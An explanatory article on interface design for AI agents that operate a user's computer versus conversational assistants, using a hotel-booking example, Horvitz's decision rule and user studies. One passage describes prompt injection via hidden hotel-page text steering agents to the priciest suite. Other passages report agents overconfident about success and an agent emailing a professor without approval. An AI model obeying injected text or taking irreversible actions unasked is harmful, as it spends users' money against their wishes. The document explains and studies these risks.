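# Interface design for AI systems that act on a user's computer and for conversational assistants

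## Assistants that answer and assistants that act

A conversational assistant is an AI system that produces text or other content for the user to read. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, for example, the user types a question and reads the reply, and nothing else changes until the user acts on it. A computer-use agent, or simply an agent, carries out tasks by operating software on the user's computer or in a browser. It clicks buttons, fills in forms and opens files, mostly through the same windows and menus the user would use.

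Conversational assistants and assistants that act on a computer both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. They differ in whether the user or the system carries out the task. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, separates "passive advice" from "active execution". It leaves out chatbots that consult outside tools, such as web search, but only give the user text to follow. It includes systems that write code if an interpreter then runs the code and changes something.

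### The two loops

A traveller's hotel has cancelled their booking a few days before the trip, and they need another room for the same dates. With a conversational assistant, the traveller explains the problem and gives the city, the dates and the price of the old room. The assistant replies with text, perhaps after searching the web. It might name a few hotels near the first one, list their prices and say which allow free cancellation. The traveller may then ask a follow-up question, check a price on the hotel's own site, ignore the advice, or open a booking site and pay. The traveller decides what to do after each reply and makes any booking themselves.

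An agent receives the same description with an instruction to make the booking. From then on the loop runs between the model and the screen. Google, in its documentation for developers, divides it into four steps, and OpenAI's *Computer use* and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describe essentially the same cycle:

1. An application sends the model the user's request and a picture of the current screen, here the search page of a booking site.
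2. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain point in the picture. Google's newer models attach a short statement of purpose, for instance that the click is meant to select the search box.
3. The application, which is separate from the model, performs the action with simulated mouse or keyboard input.
4. The application captures the screen again and sends the new picture back, and the cycle returns to the second step.

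The loop ends when the model stops requesting actions or reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds. The default limit in Anthropic's sample program is ten. A hotel booking could easily need more rounds than that, none of which has to involve input from the traveller.

Sager and colleagues write the simplest form of one round as *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *o*ₜ, *i*), where *i* is the user's instruction, *o*ₜ is what the agent observes at time *t*, and *a*ₜ is the action it takes. The policy π, in practice the model, gives each possible action a probability based on the instruction and the observation. The observation covers only part of the computer's state. A screenshot, for example, shows the window in front but not the programs running behind it. The simple form also has no memory, so an agent that used it would lose the first hotel's price when it opened the second hotel's page. Practical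 agents therefore keep a history of their observations and actions.

Agents observe the screen mainly through screenshots or text descriptions. A text description may be a web page's underlying code or its accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, fields and labels that screen readers use to read a page aloud to blind people. It lets an agent find the "Pay" button by its label instead of its position. Of the 87 agents that Sager and colleagues reviewed, 35 relied on text alone, though by 2024 screenshots had become the most common choice. Sager and colleagues favour screenshots, arguing that developers often omit labels or get them wrong, while the look of a page follows conventions that people depend on.

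The evidence that agents do better with screenshots than with page text is suggestive at best. On a set of tasks from realistic websites, text-reading agents succeeded less than 10% of the time, and agents that used screenshots reached 38%. But the screenshot agents also ran on large vision models such as GPT-4V, so the improvement could have come from the pictures, the better model, or both. The figures also date from 2024 or earlier. On artificially tidy web pages, text had the advantage. One agent that normally used both text and screenshots lost 75% of its performance when the researchers removed the text.

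Anthropic's current toolset gives the model 17 ordinary actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing key combinations, waiting for a page to load and zooming in on small print. The model can request several at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. The application runs them in order and stops at the first failure.

A failure that produces no error message is harder to catch. Anthropic warns that its model Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take and evaluate a screenshot after every step. Even then, the screen can change before the agent acts again. On a hotel site, for example, someone else can book the last room between the screenshot and the click. Most research, according to Sager and colleagues, assumes that the screen does not change between the agent's actions.

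### When a mistake takes effect

Suppose both systems get the dates wrong by one night. The conversational assistant recommends a hotel that has rooms on the wrong nights. This does harm only if the traveller acts on the recommendation. To book, they must enter dates on a booking site and look at a payment page, and they may notice the error at either step. The agent, however, books the wrong nights before the traveller has read anything about the booking.

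The harm from an agent's mistake depends on the action. Most steps in booking a hotel, such as scrolling, sorting by price and opening a hotel's page, do not commit the traveller to anything, but paying does. If the rate allows free cancellation, a mistaken booking takes a few minutes to undo. Otherwise, the traveller may lose the money. Google advises developers to supervise its tool closely on important tasks and to avoid using it for "actions where serious errors cannot be corrected". Read literally, that advice could rule out booking a non-refundable room.

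The safety of a conversational assistant depends on how willing the user is to check its answers. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which takes more than suspicion. A traveller who distrusts every recommendation will never overrely on the assistant, but will also reject good advice and spend more time searching. Both terms also apply to agents, where the user may have to accept or reject a proposed plan, a request for permission or a finished booking.

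Outsiders can cause some wrong outputs through prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that an AI system reads as an instruction although it does not come from the user. For example, a dishonest hotel could use lettering too faint for a person to notice to add an instruction to its page for any AI system to choose its most expensive suite. This can work because the model receives the traveller's request and the hotel's page together and has to work out which text to obey. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

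Text that poses as the user's instructions can lead a conversational assistant to give a bad recommendation, but it can lead an agent to make a purchase. Anthropic notes that the risk grows when the agent works in applications that require a login. The company trains its models to resist such text and also runs classifiers that scan screenshots for it. When a classifier flags something suspicious, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Google offers a similar scan as an option. These measures do not eliminate the risk, and Anthropic still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions.

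### Direct manipulation and the 1997 debate

The choice between doing a task on a computer and delegating it is older than language models. In 1982 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" for a style of interface that had begun to succeed. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he gives it three principles. The objects and actions of interest stay visible. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a special syntax. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and the user sees its effect at once. Dragging a file into a folder follows all three principles, and the user can reverse it by dragging the file out again.

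Shneiderman's own main demonstration was FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as coloured marks arranged by year and popularity. When a user moved a slider for length or clicked a category, the marks for films that didn't match disappeared within a tenth of a second.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory worked on programs she called software agents, which learn a user's preferences, take the initiative, and keep running while the user does something else. She compared such a program to a travel agent who knows what a client likes and buys a ticket on the client's behalf. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from her debates with Shneiderman at two conferences in early 1997.

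Shneiderman's greatest fear was that people would no longer be responsible for what their computers did. He argued that people can take responsibility for a computer's actions only if they can predict them, and that the designers of agents rarely gave users a way to monitor them. He also doubted that software could infer what people want from a vaguely stated goal. He thought even occasional surprises would make users anxious and lead them to stop using agents, as pilots sometimes switch off automatic controls they do not understand. A press release from CHI 97 (1997), the second of the two conferences, summarized the position by saying that people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

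A colleague borrowed Shneiderman's autofocus camera to photograph the debate, but most of the pictures were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague who used it and possibly the manufacturer. A traveller with a room booked for the wrong nights would have similar trouble deciding whom to blame.

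Maes feared that users would be overloaded, because the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, its new users had little training, and people had a growing number of things to keep track of. "We cannot just add more and more sliders and buttons," she said. She also thought people would rather not do some jobs at all, however good the interface. She would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. Her laboratory had built a marketplace called Kasbah, where the owner of a second-hand CD could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and hold firm on the price until near the end of two months.

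By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than its billing suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, since an agent works in the same application as the user, who must always be able to bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", welcoming clever, adaptive algorithms beneath the surface as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. Maes attributed part of the disagreement to subject matter, because Shneiderman built tools for trained professionals with orderly data and she built them for casual users of a disorderly web. Neither offered much measurement on the central question, and Shneiderman closed by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks.

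When asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she limited her work to problems where errors do little harm, such as an agent suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Booking a hotel is close to her own travel-agent example, but it falls outside that limit if the rate is non-refundable. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces today's agents to this period and to Eric Horvitz's work on when software should act on its own and when it should ask.

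### What users can get in late 2026

Agents of this kind are now consumer products. On 19 November 2026, Friedman announced in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (2026) that Google's Gemini assistant could operate apps and websites for Mac users. Other popular assistants already had the feature, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf* (2026). Google suggests, for example, using it to go through a folder of clothing photographs and prepare the items for sale on resale sites. At launch, the feature required a paid subscription and was available only in the United States.

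Users can ask for both kinds of work in the same chat window. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app* that the user types "@Computer use" in a message, and Gemini finds the right app, draws up a plan and carries it out in a background window while the user does other things. Meta's Muse can also work with apps and data on a Mac, and can continue on a remote machine when the user's computer is offline. OpenAI's Dots offers a similar service. So the traveller could ask Gemini where to stay and, one message later, tell it to book the room. A mistake in the booking would take effect at a different point from a mistake in the recommendation.

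When the traveller hands over the booking, the interface needs several controls that a plain conversation does not. Before the agent starts, the traveller sets its permission scope, which is the apps, files, accounts and sites it may see or change within the operating system's limits. The traveller may also get a plan review, which lets them read, edit or refuse the agent's intended steps before it takes any.

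While the agent works, it may show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it, most obviously a payment. A product that asks too often risks approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive to the prompts. An automated action check instead uses a separate model to allow or block each action. Google's developer tool combines the two approaches, with a safety system that can allow an action, block it or require the user's confirmation. The user can also take direct control of the screen, perhaps to type in a card number, and later hand it back to the agent, which is called a takeover.

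After the agent acts, the user can read the action trace, a record of what the agent did and why. If the agent entered the wrong dates, a good trace would let the traveller find the step where that happened, ideally in time to cancel the hotel booking for free.

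## Deciding whether to answer, ask or act

Plan reviews, approval prompts and takeovers take up the user's time, and a plain answer needs none of them. A traveller who asks which part of the city is quietest at night only wants an answer. If they ask for a room in the same chain, on the same nights and at the old price, the system could reasonably book it. "Sort out my hotel" is harder, because the system could list options, ask what the traveller cares about or book the nearest room it finds.

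### Which tasks suit an agent

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how someone should delegate it. The list is a proposal from Google DeepMind and is not based on an experiment, and parts of it, such as computing cost, matter more to developers than to users. For the hotel booking, the important characteristics are whether the traveller can state the goal in advance, check the result easily and reverse the booking, and how much harm a mistake would do. How well the traveller knows the software also matters, though it is not on the list.

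An agent can work from a goal such as "three nights from Friday, under $150, within walking distance of the old hotel". "Somewhere nice" is much less useful, and the traveller may only discover what they mean after seeing a few hotels. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, where a person has to keep supplying preferences over several rounds. For this kind of task, offering a few options would work better than completing a booking.

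A traveller who has an agent book a hotel can check the dates, price and cancellation terms on the confirmation page in a few seconds. To find out whether the agent picked the best hotel available, they would have to repeat much of the search. If their flight is boarding, they may not have time to book by hand or to check the agent's choice carefully. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system. In the model, limits on time and attention can rule out both manual work and careful checking, so the worker delegates more or checks less.

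Reversibility and cost are separate matters. If an agent books the wrong $900 room with free cancellation, the traveller loses nothing as long as they notice in time to cancel, but if it books the wrong $40 room with no refund, they lose the $40.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied which of these features people respond to. They had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students used it to find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two days of work and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

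Participants wanted to be asked most about the email, with an average rating of 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was also lowest for the email, at 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for the others. Participants wanted approval least for the assignment check, even though the researchers had classed it as the task with the highest stakes.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone do not make people withdraw trust, and that an irreversible action visible to others probably does. They acknowledge that the email and the assignment check differed in several ways. One difference that seems especially important is that in the assignment check the agent only named a file and left the student to submit it, so it was working as a conversational assistant. The comparison is good evidence that people want more control over an action than over advice, even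 important advice, but it cannot separate the effect of reversibility from the effect of the stakes. The study also used invented documents and a test email account, so no mistake could damage a student's grades.

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it and still thought it should have paused for a review. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission, even if it acted competently.

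Familiarity with the software affects how well the user can judge what the agent is doing. Someone who has used a booking site for years may know that the advertised price leaves out a cleaning fee and look for the fee on the payment page. A new user might approve the same page without noticing the fee.

Some tasks aren't worth delegating. Tomašev and colleagues argue that if a task is short, unimportant and predictable, the effort of specifying and checking it can exceed its value. Users may also want to do a task themselves because they enjoy it, as some travellers enjoy choosing hotels. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) includes four factors in a person's willingness to delegate a task: their motivation for doing it, difficulty, risk and trust.

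### Horvitz's rule

Two years after the debate between Shneiderman and Maes, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed a way to combine automation with direct manipulation. His test case was LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of which called for using the calendar.

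The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the only choices are acting and doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the system has understood the goal, *B* the benefit of acting on a correct guess, and *H* the harm of acting on a wrong one, both measured against doing nothing. Acting is better when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*). If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is one half.

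Horvitz then added the option of asking. Take some invented values for the hotel. A right booking is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 0.1, for the interruption, and a wrong booking costs *L*. The agent's question is a simple one, such as whether to book a particular room. If the traveller says yes, the agent books it, and if they say no, it does nothing. The expected values are then:

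- doing nothing: 0
- asking: *p*(1 − 0.1) + (1 − *p*)(−0.1) = *p* − 0.1
- acting: *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is greater than 0.1. Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a wrong booking, (1 − *p*)*L*, is less than the 0.1 lost by asking, which means *p* must be greater than 1 − 0.1/*L*.

| Cost of a wrong action, *L* | Ask when *p* exceeds | Act without asking when *p* exceeds | Act when *p* exceeds, if asking is impossible |
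|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.952 |

When *L*, the loss from a wrong action, is 1, the agent can skip the question if it expects less than a one in ten chance of being wrong. When *L* is 20, as it might be for an expensive room with no refund, that chance has to be below one in 200. If *L* is less than about 0.11, asking is never the best choice. For example, sorting the hotels by price when the traveller wanted them by rating wastes a second or two, which is less time than a question would take.

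When LookOut did nothing, the user had to carry on by hand. A conversational assistant can usually give a useful answer instead, and the rule can include this option. Suppose a list of suitable hotels is worth 0.5 to the traveller, who still has to make the booking. Asking for permission to book is then better than giving the list only when *p* is above 0.6. If asking is impossible and *L* is 20, booking is better than giving the list only when *p* is above about 0.976. So a system that is half sure what the traveller wants should give the list, even though it could operate the booking site.

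Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less harmful. LookOut never saved an appointment itself, so the user only had to notice an error and correct it. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. An agent can do something similar by filling in the booking form and stopping before payment, which lowers *L* without requiring a better guess.

The values in the rule can change from moment to moment. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted window is then more annoying. It falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more from a delay. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves.

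### Choosing which question to ask

LookOut had to decide whether the user wanted one particular thing. A traveller might want any of several hotels, for reasons they have not mentioned. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the same reasoning to many possible goals. Its agent gives each goal a probability and finds the action with the best expected value. For each question it might ask, it considers the possible answers, updates the probabilities for each one and calculates how much better its best action would be. It asks the most valuable question if the expected gain is greater than the penalty for asking, and otherwise it acts.

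Suppose there is a 60% chance that the traveller wants to be near the station and a 40% chance that they want to be near the conference centre. A right booking is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −1. Booking near the station now has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. A clear answer would raise this to 1, so the question is worth 0.8, far more than the 0.1 penalty for asking it. A question about pillows is worth nothing if the agent would book the same room whatever the answer.

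Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, predicting which flight a user would choose, and shopping from requests with details removed. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the guessing and diagnosis tasks, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, while an agent that kept asking until its confidence reached a tuned threshold scored 11.49. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, and a single confidence threshold does not reflect that difference. The researchers chose the penalty for each question, so the experiments don't measure how much questions bother real users.

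*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the best question to ask a user may not be about whatever the agent is least sure of, and that users can't always supply the missing fact. For example, an agent can look up whether a hotel has a lift, which the traveller may not know, but only the traveller can say whether they would pay $20 more for a quieter street.

OpenAI gives its models a looser version of the same rule. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) instructs the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. Neither instruction includes numbers, so the model has to judge how harmful a mistake would be and how disruptive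 an interruption would be.

### What the rule leaves out

The thresholds are only as good as the agent's estimate of *p*, and agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Agents gave the best-calibrated estimates when told to look for bugs in the work.

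These figures measure whether the agent completes the task, whereas Horvitz's *p* is the probability that it has understood what the user wants. An agent can understand a request and still enter the wrong dates. OpenAI treats such execution errors as a separate risk in the Model Spec. But the decision whether to book a room should depend on the probability that the whole booking will be right, so overconfidence about execution is as harmful as overconfidence about the goal.

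The harm from overconfidence depends on *L*. When *L* is 1, an agent that estimates its chance of being right at 0.77 still asks, because it needs 0.9 to act, so its overconfidence does no harm. When *L* is 0.3, it needs only about 0.67, so it acts. If its real chance of being right is 0.22, acting has an expected value of about −0.01, compared with 0.12 for asking.

Overconfidence also varies with the tools an agent uses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search systematically makes agents overconfident because the results are noisy. An agent that searches the web to compare hotels may therefore be too confident in its conclusions.

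Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained to estimate at each step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. In a simulated household, their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agents could recognize from the first step which tasks they were likely to fail, but they were worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

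An average gap of even a few hundredths is too large for the most expensive mistakes. With *L* at 20, the agent must distinguish a 99.5% chance of being right from, for example, a 97% chance. A developer would need to see about 600 similar bookings in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was below one in 200. For a costly room with no refund, asking every time is more sensible than relying on the agent's estimate.

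The example also subtracts the same 0.1 for every question, so ten questions cancel out the value of a right booking, but the tenth may well annoy the traveller more than the first. Approval fatigue can also make the traveller's answers less reliable. If *p* is 0.9 and *L* is 20, asking is worth 0.8 when the traveller rejects every wrong proposal. If they approve half of the wrong ones, asking is worth −0.2, and doing nothing would be better.

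Delegation regret is a separate problem for the rule. The students disliked the unapproved email even when they thought it was good, so for them a right action taken without permission was worth less than 1. If someone values being consulted at more than the 0.1 the rule deducts for a question, the agent should ask even when it is certain the action is right. The rule can account for this only if the designer includes the value of being consulted.

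### What people wanted in Apple's study

The study by Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, better shows how people themselves make these distinctions. The researchers first reviewed nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025, including Anthropic's computer use tool, OpenAI's Operator and Google's Project Mariner. They watched demonstrations and spent 30 minutes with each agent they could install. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) describe the same review but count eleven agents, apparently because two ran on two platforms each.

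Cheng and colleagues then showed their draft list of design considerations to eight designers, engineers and researchers in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. The final taxonomy has 21 considerations in four groups. Seven concern the user's request, including how ambiguous it is and whether the user has a definite goal. Six concern what the agent explains about its work, and four concern the user's control over the agent, including what happens before a high-impact step. The last four concern what the user understands about the agent's abilities, reach and risks, and about the software it operates.

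For the second part, 20 people gave instructions to what they thought was an agent but was actually a researcher in another room, moving the mouse and typing. This method, called a Wizard-of-Oz study, lets researchers test an interface before the technology behind it works. Half of the participants booked holiday homes and half shopped online. They typed requests into a chat window, watched the "agent" work on the website and could press a button to interrupt it.

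The researchers planned some of the "agent's" difficulties. In the holiday task, a request for a trip to Springfield matched several towns, a search for waterfront homes under $500 a night got stuck in a loop, and the "agent" chose the wrong dates. Other tasks involved making a payment or contacting someone.

People with a specific goal wanted the agent to do the whole task and come back when it was done. One participant, describing a routine they would automate, wanted it to follow exact steps in an exact order. When people were exploring, such as when planning a trip to an unfamiliar country, they wanted the agent to make suggestions and work things out with them, and they were more forgiving of mistakes.

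Participants disagreed about ambiguous requests. Some wanted the agent to make a reasonable assumption, perhaps using their location or calendar, as long as a wrong choice would not take them far from what they wanted. One participant accepted a guess between two similar paths but objected when the choice was between two completely different products. Dong and colleagues similarly reason that a question is valuable only if the answer would change what happens. Another participant, who was browsing, did not want the agent to assume anything, because they might never learn that there had been a choice.

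Participants agreed much more about irreversible steps. They consistently wanted the agent to get explicit permission before taking one, such as buying something they could not cancel or starting a voice call with customer service. They didn't necessarily want to be involved earlier. One wanted the agent to do everything up to the final click, including logging in and adding the payment method. Another thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over larger sums. In Horvitz's terms, participants wanted the threshold for acting to rise with *L*.

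One participant's example fits the rule less well. They wanted the agent to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time. They did not consider the task high-stakes, but they did not know the system and could not tell whether everything was right. Under the rule, a low *L* would favour acting, but the rule has no term for the participant's need to check the work.

Several people also expected the agent to consider whether they were present. It could discuss small decisions with them while they were watching, or make those decisions itself and report them later if they were away. At risky steps, they wanted it to stop and return control to them even if they were absent. Horvitz had similarly treated interruptions as more or less disruptive depending on what the user was doing.

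All 21 considerations came up in the sessions and no new ones did. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers designed the tasks around it and used it to sort the participants' comments. The participants and the interviewed practitioners all worked for the same technology company, and the researchers warn that colleagues may have given answers they thought the team wanted. All 20 participants had read about, watched or used such agents before, and all the tasks took place in a browser.

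The study had a person imitate the agent, and a person cannot reproduce software's speed or typical errors, so it is a poor guide to how often people would interrupt a real agent. It is better evidence about permission, since people can know that they want to be asked before a payment without having seen an agent fail. The students in the OpenClaw study did use a working agent, and they too wanted it to get their approval before an action they could not undo.

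### Five roles for the user

Products often describe an agent by how much it does alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability. To show this, they keep the model, its tools and the user's request the same at every level and change only how the agent works with the user. Their example is a report on the economic impact of generative AI, but the roles also apply to the hotel example.

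| User's role | What the user does | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | The traveller searches the site and has the agent summarize reviews |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over | The agent makes a shortlist while the traveller checks the trains |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent asks whether price or location matters more, then continues |
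| Approver | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off important actions | The agent chooses a room and asks before paying |
| Observer | Reads the log and can only stop the agent altogether | The agent chooses the room and pays for it |

Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and for people who want to learn a skill. The collaborator role suits tasks that the agent can only partly do, or that the user wants to share. The approver role can save a lot of effort when a task involves many small decisions, though users may end up approving everything without thinking. The researchers doubt that the observer role is usually worth the risk, except in closed test environments and for work so complex that human involvement would make it worse.

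*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses all five levels of the scheme to describe the agents that organizations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels.

Participants in Apple's study moved between roles. Cheng and colleagues compare their findings with the five roles and conclude that people need to switch between reviewing the agent's work and controlling it as the situation changes. During a single booking, a traveller might be a collaborator while choosing a neighbourhood, an observer while the agent checks 40 hotels for free rooms, and an approver at the payment page. The findings suggest that a product with one permanent role is too rigid, but they come from what 20 people said and did with a simulated agent, so they do not establish how often people would switch roles in ordinary use.

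This switching fits the scheme poorly because some controls are available only at certain levels. A collaborator can take over the screen, but a consultant may only be able to send messages, and an observer can do neither. If a booking product treated the traveller only as an approver, they could refuse the room at the payment page but might have no way to open the map and pick a different street. The advice about high stakes also needs adjusting. Paying for a room with no refund may be the riskiest part of the task, but participants wanted to control only that final click and were happy to let the agent do everything before it.

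The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels has a related weakness. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and the testers then add human help until it reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that needs no help counts as fully autonomous. With a target of 90%, such an agent could still be wrong one time in ten, whereas Horvitz's rule with *L* at 20 allows one error in 200. The test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, but a user may want to be asked for other reasons.

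The roles describe single steps better than whole products. The researchers also suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, which fits this reading because the agent could still act with less autonomy at any point. A booking agent certified up to the approver level could search for an hour without interrupting the traveller, discuss neighbourhoods when the traveller wanted to, and still have to ask before it paid.

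## Presenting answers for research and advice

A traveller who only asks for advice decides whether to believe an answer, rather than whether to approve a payment. The interface can make it easier or harder to judge the answer. If they ask whether a hotel allows free cancellation, or which of several hotels to choose, the reply can have several parts that each let them check something different.

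| Part of the reply | What the traveller can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Whether it fits what they already know | It may be wrong or leave out a condition, and it reads just as smoothly |
| Sources | Whether the hotel's own page gives the same terms | The page may not exist or may not support the claim |
| Statement of uncertainty | Which claims to check first | The stated confidence may be too high, or the traveller may misread it |
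| Alternatives | What they would give up by choosing one hotel over another | The list may omit the best option or contain near-copies |
| Follow-up question | Whether the assistant has the facts it needs | It may ask about something irrelevant and miss what matters |
| Long cited report | The evidence behind many claims at once | It may contain more citations than anyone will check |

### Two rates instead of one

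Measuring appropriate reliance requires two rates, the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they reject. A single measure of trust or agreement can rise even when people reject a smaller share of wrong answers.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions about hotels and gets 70 right. With a plain interface, users accept 80% of the right answers and reject 60% of the wrong ones. When a new version adds a fluent explanation to every answer, users accept 90% of the right answers but reject only 20% of the wrong ones.

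| | Plain version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 30 | 18 | 6 |
| All answers accepted, out of 100 | 68 | 87 |
| Users' final answers that are correct, out of 100 | 74 | 69 |

Users trust the new version more but do worse with it overall. They do 10 percentage points better with it when the assistant is right and 40 points worse when the assistant is wrong, so they would do better overall if the assistant were right more than 80% of the time. On questions with more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

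### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both rates in an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta and weren't told that it was right half the time. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

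| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Final answers correct, with Theta right 50% of the time | The same, if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both kinds of answer. Adding sources to a bare answer improved both rates. The last column is calculated from the two measured rates and assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant the same way, though they would probably trust it more. Even so, it shows why no design is best at every level of accuracy. Sources alone do best when Theta is right half of the time, and adding an explanation helps once Theta is right more than about 57% of the time.

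People rejected fewer than a third of the wrong answers in every condition. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The differences between the designs are therefore more informative than the rejection rates.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and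 highlight them. But none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the study doesn't show whether one would also lead people to reject a right answer.

Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. Participants wanted to ask one 71.4% of the time when a correct answer came without an explanation, and 28.2% of the time when it came with one. The drop was almost as large for wrong answers, where a follow-up question would have been more useful.

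Easier access to the evidence seems to help readers judge and revise an AI's claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that links each claim about a dataset to the steps of the analysis behind it. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did with no explanation. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the program code, perhaps because the steps were easier to read. These results are accuracy ratings, not decisions to accept or reject claims. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) reports a lab study in which readers could open a citation first to an excerpt and then to the evidence cited in that excerpt. They wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims, with about the same effort as chatting with the papers.

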